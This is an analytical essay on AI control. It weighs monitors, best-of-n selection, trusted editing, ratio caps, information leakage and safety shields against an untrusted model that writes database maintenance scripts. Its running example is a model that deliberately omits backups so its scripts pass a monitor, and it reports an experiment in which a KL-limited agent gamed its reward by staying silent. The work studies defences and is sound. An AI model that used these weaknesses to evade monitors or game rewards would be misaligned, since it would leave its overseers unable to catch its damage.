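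Programming offers a closer parallel to the maintenance scripts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the standard tests of HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, as the filter. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each of a range of models, then ran those that passed on a much more thorough set of hidden tests. Solutions from weaker models were more likely to pass the standard tests and fail the thorough ones. The same was true on a second collection, and both results came largely from programming problems whose tests were poor.

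This puts a ceiling on resampling. If 80 per cent of a model's passing solutions are correct, resampling until one passes gives a correct solution at most 80 per cent of the time on average, and a stronger model that is right 85 per cent of the time on its first try will always beat it. (The percentages are invented, but the argument is theirs.)

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong one that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. Even ignoring the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the value of a correct one, the best number could be zero. The models date from 2024 and newer ones surely do better on these problems, but the ceiling comes from the checker's mistakes, and more attempts don't remove it.

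### Keeping the least suspicious script

A company that distrusts its threshold might draw n scripts from the untrusted model and run the one the monitor rates least suspicious. This is best-of-n selection with the monitor's score as the proxy.

As in other uses of best-of-n, no script becomes more than n times as likely as under the model that writes it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution, assuming that no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draw looks at least as suspicious as script y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it looks strictly more suspicious. The company runs y if all n draws look at least as suspicious as y and they don't all look strictly more so. Hence

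P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

When single outputs have negligible probability, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio P(y)/μ(y) as n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio comes near its cap of n only for the least suspicious scripts. With n = 16, a script of median suspicion is about 2,000 times less likely under P than under μ.

This is a quantilizer's bound, but it is relative to the wrong distribution because the scripts come from the untrusted model. If that model does damage 20 per cent of the time, the bound allows damage in up to n times 20 per cent of jobs. At n = 5 that is every job, so the bound no longer limits anything.

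The monitor's errors determine what happens within the bound. Suppose nine-tenths of the damaging scripts look worse to the monitor than any harmless script, while the remaining tenth look cleaner than any harmless script, perhaps because leaving out the backup makes a script short and simple. These clean-looking damaging scripts make up 2 per cent of draws and the obvious ones 18 per cent. The company runs a damaging script if at least one of its n draws is a clean-looking damaging script or if all n are obvious ones, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ + 0.18ⁿ.

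| Scripts drawn | Chance of running a damaging script |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 7.9% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 87% |

Drawing a few scripts helps because it removes the obvious damage. After the third, each draw mostly adds another chance of getting a damaging script that the monitor misses, and by the twelfth the company would be better off without the monitor. But if the monitor rated every damaging script more suspicious than every harmless one, four draws would leave damage in only 0.16 per cent of jobs.

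With the same monitor and untrusted model, a threshold that flags the obvious damage and 5 per cent of harmless scripts would leave 2.6 per cent. It does better because it doesn't select for the cleanest-looking scripts among those that pass. Satisficing on a flawed measure of safety does less harm here than maximizing it, as we would expect from the case for mild optimization.

### Evidence on selecting by a flawed score

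Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting what people would prefer. Like the monitor, they judge an output by its appearance and make mistakes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of selecting more strongly for a reward model's score. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected the best of n answers by a small model's score and scored that answer with the large model. As n grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

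For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in the large model's score with the formula

gain = d · (α − β · d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the writer's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted well.

Under this formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, so a gain that peaks at n = 32 falls to zero at about n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues later proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although it is close when the model rarely repeats an answer.

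Reward models with more parameters or more training data were less prone to over-optimization. The size of the writing model mattered less. Selection helped a writer with 6 billion parameters less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gain peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging for filters, because it suggests that a more capable writer doesn't necessarily exploit a judge's mistakes more. But neither writer had learned to exploit that judge, so we can't infer much about one that has.

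If the small models' errors had been bell-shaped noise unrelated to quality, and quality had also followed a bell curve, stronger selection would have wasted some effort on noise but kept raising the true score. Because the true score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different shape or something other than noise is involved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

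#### Why the loss grows with the number of draws

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the fall in terms of the cap. Let e(y) be the score's error on output y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error over ordinary outputs of the model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the selected output is at most

√(Σ P(y)²/μ(y)) · √(Σ μ(y)e(y)²).

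The sum under the first root is the average of P(y)/μ(y) over selected outputs, which the cap keeps at or below N. The second root is ε. The average error on what the company runs is therefore at most √N · ε. If the monitor's typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.5 for 100 draws and 1, the whole scale, for 400 draws.

More draws also raise the chance that a very good output is among the candidates, so the best N balances the two effects. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow about as fast as √N · ε, so a more careful analysis can't remove the problem.

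They tested this on questions from three standard collections, generating about 20,000 answers to each question. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, when each of four reward models selected from 8,192 answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The last column is for an alternative rule, which I describe below the table.

| Reward model's parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic rule |
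|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic rule draws an answer and accepts it with a probability that grows with how far its score exceeds a cut-off. The operators choose a setting, β, that limits how much more likely the rule can make any answer. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of 11. Unlike in best-of-N, drawing more answers doesn't raise this limit, so the operators can search longer without relying more heavily on the score.

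Many of the differences between the two rules were within the margin of error. The quality of the reward model mattered more. With the two largest reward models, even picking the best of 8,192 answers helped a great deal. So heavy selection isn't always harmful, but you can't tell from the number of draws alone whether it will be.

#### Finding the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward can start by rising or falling as n grows, but changes direction at most once. In the script example above, safety rises until the third draw and falls afterwards.

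There is at most one turning point, so operators can look for it and stop there. In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the score's meaning for the top-scoring ones. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, a suitably softened choice gave about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n at around 50 draws or more. They also tested reward models with 44 million parameters on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where the true reward rose and then fell, they could find a setting that kept most of the gain.

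However, finding the turning point requires some true scores, so the company would have to establish which scripts in a sample really do damage, including damage nobody has thought to look for. The result would also apply only to scripts like those in the sample. If the untrusted model later wrote a new kind of clean-looking damaging script, the best number of draws would change without any sign in the monitor's scores.

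Work from 2026 focuses on the highest scores, where selection causes most of its harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses extreme value statistics to work out when best-of-N keeps improving results and when it makes them worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which fluent reasoning with corrupted steps could still earn a high reward. A monitor that reads scripts could well have the same weakness, since a missing backup step doesn't make a script less fluent.

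### Filtering first and choosing the fastest afterwards

The company has a speed score as well as a monitor, so it might draw n scripts, discard those the monitor flags and run the fastest of the rest. In the original example, 2 per cent of draws are damaging scripts that pass the monitor. If these are also the fastest, the company runs one whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18 per cent for 10 draws and 87 per cent for 100. Picking at random among the scripts that pass would keep the risk at 2.6 per cent for any number of draws.

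Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this combination. They separate contamination, the unsafe outputs that get through the filter, from amplification, the extra probability of being chosen that ranking then gives those outputs. They prove that amplification depends on how the unsafe outputs score compared with the safe ones. If unsafe outputs are sufficiently overrepresented among the highest scores, the probability of choosing one approaches 1 as n grows, however few of them the filter lets through.

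The company therefore learns very little from average accuracy. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which a fraction ε of outputs is unsafe but passes the filter, and the average errors of both the filter and the score approach zero as ε does. About 1/ε draws still make an unsafe choice likely. If a filter's average error in testing is ten times lower, the company may only be able to draw ten times as many scripts before an unsafe choice becomes just as likely.

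In a simulated example, 1 per cent of outputs were unsafe and passed the filter, and their scores varied much more than those of safe outputs. When the highest-scoring accepted output was chosen, the rate of unsafe choices rose from 2.3 per cent with one draw to 99.96 per cent with 8,192. Choosing at random among accepted outputs kept the rate near 2.3 per cent.

The results with language models were much less dramatic. For each of 714 requests meant to elicit harmful content, the researchers drew 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. One model filtered the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a third model judged whether the chosen answer was actually unsafe. Going from one draw to 256 raised the rate of unsafe choices from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent with the Beaver reward model, but lowered it to 6.8 per cent with Skywork.

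The answers and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the answers. With 256 draws, every answer that passed the filter was unsafe in 1.6 per cent of cases under either reward model. In a further 11.7 per cent of cases with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork, a safe answer passed but an unsafe one ranked higher. The judge is a fallible model, and the requests were unusually likely to produce unsafe answers, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But the experiment is good evidence that a second score can either undo or add to a filter's effect, and that which of these happens can't be told from the filter's error rate.

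Wachi and colleagues also ask how much a limit on selection would help. They limit the average ratio between the final distribution and a random choice among accepted outputs. For the maintenance scripts, an average ratio of 2 would allow damage in up to 18 per cent of jobs, whereas capping the ratio at 2 for each script would allow 5.1 per cent. Even with no selection, the 2.6 per cent that the monitor missed would remain. Such a limit can also make results less safe. With Skywork, a pessimistic rule like the one Huang and colleagues proposed chose unsafe answers in 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.8 per cent when taking the top answer.

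### What a filter does well

A monitor has advantages over a ratio test. It needs only the script, so the company can use it without access to the models' probabilities, or when the untrusted model reasons at length before writing, which makes the probability of the finished script too hard to compute. It can also accept good work that the trusted model would almost never produce. In the example, 95 per cent of harmless scripts pass.

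A filter may be enough to protect the company from accidental damage. Suppose the untrusted model is merely careless and damages records in one script out of 1,000. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to why a script is damaging, resampling lowers the rate to about one in 10,000. Accidental faults may also come with other signs of carelessness. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong solutions that passed the tests also did worse on measures of readability, such as following naming conventions and keeping lines short. A monitor could look for such signs, but a model that deliberately leaves out a backup has no reason to be careless about the rest of the script.

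The case for a filter therefore depends on whether the detection rate from testing holds for the scripts the untrusted model actually writes. It probably does if the model's faults are familiar kinds of accident, but this is much less likely if training or intent has shaped the model's output to evade monitors, which is when the company most needs protection.

The company can also use both tests, since they rely on different assumptions. Suppose it runs the untrusted model's script only if it passes both the monitor and the ratio test with k = 3, and otherwise uses a trusted script. At most 8 in 100,000 draws are damaging scripts that pass the ratio test. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of those, and the trusted replacements add damage in at most 1 in 100,000 jobs, the company does damage in at most 1.8 of every 100,000 jobs. If the monitor misses all of them, the limit is 9 in 100,000,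 the same as with the ratio test and replacement alone.

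## What does rewriting by a trusted model remove?

Trusted editing is meant to keep what the untrusted model did better, which replacement discards. Although the trusted model writes the final text, that text is roughly a draw from the trusted model's own distribution τ only if the original had little influence on the rewrite.

### An editor as a set of probabilities

Let E(z|y) be the probability that the trusted model, given the original script y, produces the rewrite z. If every script goes through the editor, the company runs z with probability

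P(z) = Σ μ(y)E(z|y),

where the sum runs over all originals y.

Now suppose that no rewrite is ever more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under τ, whatever the original was. In symbols, E(z|y) ≤ 2ᵏ · τ(z) for every y and every z. P(z) is a weighted average of the values E(z|y), and an average can't exceed a limit that every value obeys, so

P(z) ≤ 2ᵏ · τ(z).

This is the same ratio cap, which limits the expected hidden cost to 2ᵏ times the reference's. The bound no longer depends on μ, so it holds even if the untrusted model writes its originals to mislead the editor.

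An editor that ignores the original and writes its own script has k = 0, which makes it the same as replacement. If the editor returns the original unchanged, it gives probability 1 to a script that the trusted model might have written once in a trillion attempts, so its k is about 40 for that script alone.

The company can enforce the cap because both probabilities come from the trusted model. E(z|y) is its probability of writing z when it sees the original, y, and τ(z) is its probability of writing z without seeing y. If log₂(E(z|y)/τ(z)) is above k, the company discards the rewrite and runs a fresh script from the trusted model. This is the CP-k test with the editor in place of the untrusted model, so the cap is at most 2ᵏ + 1, or 9 with k = 3. But a rewrite that keeps much of the original will almost never pass.

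### Correcting a long script

Suppose a script has 300 tokens and, for simplicity, that the trusted model would choose between two equally likely tokens at each step. Any particular script then has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ under τ. The editor keeps 285 tokens and writes the other 15 afresh, so each possible rewrite has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵ given the original. This is 2²⁸⁵ times its probability under τ, a ratio of 285 bits, far above the 16.6 bits at which a cap stops limiting one-in-100,000 harm.

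This overstates the danger somewhat, because the relevant ratio is the one for all scripts that skip the backup. Suppose the editor restores a missing backup step nine times out of ten. A damaging original then stays damaging with probability 0.1, which is 10,000 times the trusted model's rate. If the untrusted model leaves out the backup in 20 per cent of its scripts, the company does damage in about 2 per cent of jobs, rising to 9 per cent if the model leaves it out in 90 per cent. To keep the ratio within a cap of 8, the editor could leave at most 8 out of every 100,000 damaging scripts unfixed.

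Light editing has the same weakness as a monitor, because it relies on a detection rate that may not hold in use. A script that lacks a backup step is also hard for an editor to fix, because it contains no bad line to correct. Kalai and colleagues point out that inspection cannot find or remove every hidden property of an output.

The company would normally edit only the scripts that the monitor flags. The earlier monitor flags 180 of the 200 damaging scripts in every 1,000, along with 40 harmless ones. If the editor repairs four out of five damaging scripts it receives, it leaves 36 unrepaired. Together with the 20 that the monitor misses, these cause damage in 5.6 per cent of the company's jobs, compared with 2.0 per cent if it replaced the flagged scripts.

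Editing keeps some of the stronger model's work in the 220 jobs with a flagged script, but it leads to one extra damaging script for about every six of those jobs. This is a terrible tradeoff when recovering lost records takes 1,000 hours. It would be reasonable if the hidden harm were an untidy log file.

To get a guarantee while editing only some scripts, the company would have to use the ratio test instead of the monitor to choose which ones to edit. Suppose half of the untrusted model's scripts pass the test with k = 3, and a capped editor, also with k = 3, rewrites the other half. The overall cap is then 8 + ½ · 8 = 12, compared with 8.5 when the company replaces the rejected scripts.

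### Choosing among eight scripts

At the other extreme, the trusted model could write eight scripts for each job, and the company could run whichever one the untrusted model picks. This is best-of-8 selection, so P(z) ≤ 8 · τ(z), however the untrusted model chooses. Picking one of eight takes three bits, and the risk is at most eight times the reference's, or 8 in 100,000 jobs. An untrusted model that picked a damaging script whenever the list contained one would come very close to this limit.

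This is a strict form of editing, in which the untrusted model only chooses among scripts the trusted model wrote. The company gives up the stronger model's writing but keeps its judgement, which can still help a lot. If each of the eight scripts has a one-in-eight chance of being very good, and the untrusted model can recognize one that is, the company runs a very good script in about 66 per cent of jobs instead of 12.5 per cent. But the untrusted model can't contribute a technique that none of the eight scripts uses.

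Suppose the untrusted model has found a harmless script that saves 35 minutes and that the trusted model would write once in a million attempts. An editor that reliably passes this script on makes it about a million times more likely, so its k is at least 19.9. Because the cap is the same for unusually good and unusually bad scripts, a k that large also allows damage to be certain. The editor may still repair every damaging script it sees, but then the company's safety comes entirely from the editor's judgement about what is damaging.

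As an intermediate option, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models write short hints for a small model that people trust more. If the untrusted model picks one of eight fixed hints, the cap is 8, meaning that no output is more than 8 times as likely as it would be if the hint were picked at random. But every hint on the list has to be harmless. If one hint is to skip steps that slow the script down, what the trusted model writes after a random hint may already be unsafe. Free-form hints are worse because even 20 tokens at one bit each carry 20 bits, and the guarantee runs out at 16.6 bits.

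### How many bits get through

The three bits in the last example are a special case of a general measure. Kalai and colleagues use "maximal leakage", a quantity from information theory that limits how much an output can reveal about a hidden message. Applied to an editor, with the original as the message, it is

L = log₂ Σ max E(z|y),

where the maximum is over originals y and the sum is over rewrites z. If the editor ignores the original, the maxima add up to 1 and L is zero. If it copies the original, every maximum is 1 and L is the logarithm of the number of possible scripts. If the editor obeys a cap of 2ᵏ, each maximum is at most 2ᵏ · τ(z), so L is at most k.

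| What the editor does | Bits of the original that can get through | Damaging script at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the original | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Uses it to choose one of eight trusted scripts | 3 | 8 in 100,000 |
| Keeps 285 of 300 tokens | 285 | No useful limit |
| Copies it | 300 | No useful limit |

Low leakage is not enough for safety, as with the optimizer limited to a few bits of output. If the untrusted model's original text determines whether the editor produces a harmless script or a damaging one, the editor leaks only one bit, but the untrusted model can still run the damaging script every night.

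The same reasoning explains the leakage bound for consensus sampling, the rule that draws from a group of models and accepts outputs that several of them could have produced. The bound is log₂(R + 1) bits, where R is the maximum number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove it by describing a second procedure with exactly the same results:

1. Draw R outputs, using only the safe models.
2. Go down the list and accept each output with a probability equal to the sum of the s smallest probabilities that any of the models give it, divided by the sum of the probabilities that the s safe models give it.
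3. Return the first accepted output, or abstain if none is accepted.

In each round, the safe models draw y with their average probability. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which is also the probability that y has in each round of the real algorithm. So although the real algorithm often draws from unsafe models, the result is the same as if those models had only helped to pick a number from 1 to R + 1, with the last number meaning "abstain". That choice is about 2.3 bits when R = 4 (five options) and three bits when R = 7, as in the choice among eight scripts.

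A second proof treats abstention as one more output. It compares the sampler with a reference distribution that abstains with probability 1/(R + 1) and otherwise follows the safe models. No output is more than R + 1 times as likely as under this reference, so an output carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits about a secret message on average. In the earlier image experiment, each hidden card number took 67 bits. Four rounds of consensus sampling (R = 4) let through at most 2.3 bits on average, while the editor that keeps 285 tokens leaves room for four whole card numbers.

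### Untrusted controllers

Control engineers have a similar problem when a controller performs well but is too complicated to verify. A common solution is the Simplex architecture, which *S3A* (2012) describes as a way to use an untrusted subsystem safely in a safety-critical system. The paper mentions uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a design in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors it and can hand over control to a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. To make sure the handover comes early enough, engineers calculate the "recoverable" states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre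 that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers built on large pretrained models, stresses that the safe backup controller need not match the advanced one's abilities. This is encouraging for replacement. The company is even better off than a pilot, because a database can usually go one night without maintenance, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

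But classical Simplex needs a proof in advance that its baseline controller is safe, and nobody can prove that about a trusted language model. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at runtime can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The checks work because engineers can define a collision precisely.

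#### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put a similar safeguard around an agent that is still learning. They compute a "shield" in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield changes an action only if the action could lead to a violation, a property they call minimum interference.

One example of shielding is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Within these limits, the agent is free to learn how to save energy, which the shield has no information about.

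Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. In the driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

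The agent itself may remain as unsafe as before. If it gets the reward for the corrected action, training gives it no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe one, so the shield has to stay on afterward. An external cap has the same drawback for people who want the search itself to be mild.

#### Three ways to change an action

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares replacement, projection and masking, which restricts the agent to safe actions. All three have close counterparts among the procedures for scripts.

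| Method | Counterpart | Where the probability of unsafe actions goes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Resampling with a perfect filter | To safe actions, in proportion to the agent's own preferences |
| Replacement | Replacement | To a fixed fallback, or evenly over the safe actions |
| Projection | Editing | To the edge of the safe set |

When the list of actions is finite, masking divides each safe action's probability by the total probability of all safe actions. Resampling until a script passes gives exactly the same distribution.

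Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, which usually lies on the boundary of the safe set. It therefore turns many different unsafe actions into the most extreme ones the rule permits. Suppose a rule requires a company to keep backups for at least seven days, and the untrusted model writes a script that keeps them for one. An editor that makes the smallest change will write seven, even if the trusted model would ordinarily have written thirty. The result obeys the rule but isn't ordinary behaviour, and projection doesn't guarantee a cap on the ratio between an action's probability after editing and its probability under the trusted model.

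The survey's benchmark ran five learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds, on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor. All three methods prevented every violation, while unprotected agents still committed some after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and altered fewer actions than projection did. Projection could fail to find a solution because of small numerical errors, and when it chose an action on the boundary, few safe actions tended to remain for the next step.

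Adding a penalty whenever the safeguard stepped in improved the reward and reduced interventions. The survey warns that such a penalty could lead to reward hacking elsewhere. The company's equivalent would be to train the untrusted model against the monitor, which would give the model practice at writing scripts that the monitor misses. Training against a verified safety function would not teach a model to get unsafe actions through, because such a function never passes one.

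These results come from two small tasks with known physics, so they are weak evidence that replacing an output is generally better than editing it. They agree with the arithmetic for scripts, where editing keeps more of the original but gives a weaker guarantee.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) examine a side effect they call action aliasing. Several unsafe actions can project to the same safe one, so the learning agent loses information about how they differ. This hinders training, and they find the problem worse when the safeguard is part of the policy than when it is part of the environment. For an external cap, this loss of information is useful, because an editor that turns many originals into one script lets fewer bits through. But projection passes every safe action unchanged, so an untrusted model can still choose freely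 among those.

### Harm that someone has to specify

In control engineering, this freedom is intentional. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that learns the best policy behind a good enough filter gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that is safe without one. Their "perfect" filter changes an action only if it would take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. Because the filter passes every safe action unchanged, the agent can still do whatever the best safe policy does. On a standard set of simulated tasks, their agents committed no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered agents.

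This is very good news if the filter's definition of failure is complete. If it isn't, then by the theorem a maximizer keeps its full strength inside the permitted set, including the part that contains the unlisted harm. Suppose the company's rules forbid scripts that delete whole tables or run for more than an hour. The fastest script that obeys both rules still skips the backup. By contrast, a cap of 16 limits selection to four bits even where nobody has written a rule.

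*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies the limits of such rules for language models that use tools. It considers gates that must allow an action, block it or substitute another before anything irreversible happens. Such a gate is "transparent" if it never alters a sequence of actions that obeys the rules. Ray proves that adding substitution to blocking doesn't let a safe and transparent gate enforce any additional policies. Substitution can preserve more useful work than blocking, but it doesn't protect against any new kind of harm.

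Even a written rule may be hard to check. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and makes payments. A gate can reliably enforce a daily limit on transfers by adding up the day's transfers. A rule against sending personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because someone or something has to judge whether a message contains personal information. If that judgement can be wrong, the guarantee has to be stated in terms of error rates, as it was for the monitor.

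Stopping unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which safeguards intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe single actions, but agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and they argue that this is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment. Engineers can supply that model for a water tank or an aircraft. The resulting guarantee is stronger than any ratio cap provides, since it rules out the listed harms completely, but it doesn't cover unlisted harms, which mild optimization was meant to address.

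A trusted model may prevent some of that harm. It usually includes a backup step because people who write such scripts usually do, whether or not the company requires one. Light editing makes little use of this habit because the editor mostly copies the script it is given. If the untrusted model only picks among eight harmless hints and the trusted model writes the whole script, the script is much more likely to include a backup step. The company can then add a shield against the kinds of damage it already knows about.

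## Is there a reference distribution that is both safe and useful?

A ratio cap limits expected harm to a multiple of the reference distribution's expected harm, so its safety depends on the reference. In the running example, the trusted model does hidden damage once in 100,000 scripts, but that figure is an assumption. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on problems in the theory of agents, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ask where a quantilizer's trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

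Careful engineers are the obvious source for a reference distribution, since they rarely skip a backup. But the company can't use them directly in a ratio test, because nobody can calculate the probability that an engineer would write a given script. It needs a model that has learned to imitate them, and τ is then the model's distribution, which may differ from the engineers'.

### What an imitator can't rule out

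*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a careful imitator will sometimes do things its teachers never would, because it hasn't seen enough data to rule those actions out.

Suppose the company's engineers never skip a backup, and the imitator has learned from 99,998 of their scripts. We would also expect to see no skipped backups in those scripts if the engineers skipped one in a million. Laplace's rule, a standard estimate for an event that hasn't happened in n trials, gives the event a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. An imitator that followed this rule would skip the backup once in 100,000 scripts, although the engineers never do.

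A cap of 16 then allows damage in 16 of 100,000 jobs, which may be acceptable. But if the company moves to a new kind of database, for which the imitator has seen only 98 scripts, the estimate rises to 1 in 100 and the same cap allows damage in 16 of 100 jobs.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. It rewards the imitator for giving high probability to what the teachers did, which amounts to reducing the KL divergence of the teachers from the imitator. If the imitator skips the backup once in 100 scripts and otherwise writes exactly as the engineers do, that divergence is only 0.01 nats. The imitator's divergence from the engineers is infinite, because it sometimes skips the backup and they never do. Cohen and colleagues point out that a system can therefore have a very small KL divergence from an imitator, as can the imitator's teachers, while the system's divergence from the teachers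 is infinite.

The company could test the trusted model directly, since the bound on harm depends only on how much harm that model does. But to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its scripts cause damage, the company would have to examine about 300,000 scripts and find no damage of any kind, and the result wouldn't cover new kinds of job.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes the problem with novel situations precise. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about its teachers and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any event that hasn't happened yet, one hypothesis is that the teachers will behave as usual until the event and then maximize some particular reward. No past behaviour counts against this hypothesis, so it loses weight only for having a longer program. If it takes Δ more bits to describe, its weight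 is lower by a factor of at most 2^Δ. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the maximizer's behaviour at least 2^−Δ of its probability.

A reward-seeking agent can wait for a simple unprecedented event and then maximize reward, while diverging from the imitator by no more than about Δ bits. More training data makes such events harder to find, but it helps little because the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

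The proof limits the ratio for every sequence of actions, so it applies to ratio caps as well as to KL limits. A cap of Δ bits or more wouldn't stop the maximizer. Δ includes the length of a program that searches for good plans, so a cap of four bits is probably far below it. The theorem is therefore a problem for loose caps, but much less of one for tight caps. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if something goes wrong for an ideally careful learner, we should expect it to go wrong for real ones as they become more careful.

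### The silent teacher

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Another model scored how positive those replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. The agent started as a copy of Mixtral, and a limit on its KL divergence from Mixtral (10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens) was supposed to keep its behaviour ordinary.

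The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. The agents with 10 nats tried the same approach with moderate success.

Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Once a conversation contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so further silence adds almost no divergence. When the researchers made conversations longer without raising the limit, silence did not become rarer under the 10-nat limit and became more common under the 20-nat limit. In automated comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated plain Mixtral a better teacher than the 10-nat agents in about 85 per cent of cases and than the 20-nat agents in about 89 per cent.

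If an agent always does something and stays within 10 nats of Mixtral, Mixtral must do the same thing in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing while a student apologizes for bothering them. If they are right, Mixtral gives silence more probability than the people it learned from would, as the theory predicts for simple behaviour. They didn't check this against the training data, though, and the experiment had only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

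The limit was also much looser than the caps considered for the maintenance scripts. Ten nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, whereas a cap of 16 would allow that event in about one in 1,400 conversations. So I think the experiment is decent evidence that imitators overrate some simple behaviour, but weak evidence against tight caps.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would rather use a pessimistic imitator, from earlier work by some of the same researchers. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about its teachers and gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis in the set. If one plausible hypothesis is that the engineers never skip the backup, the imitator never skips it either. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the teachers, so a cap relative to the imitator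 is also a cap relative to the teachers.

These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator does nothing and asks a person for help. It should need to ask less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. Its chance of asking can therefore exceed 10 per cent only a finite number of times.

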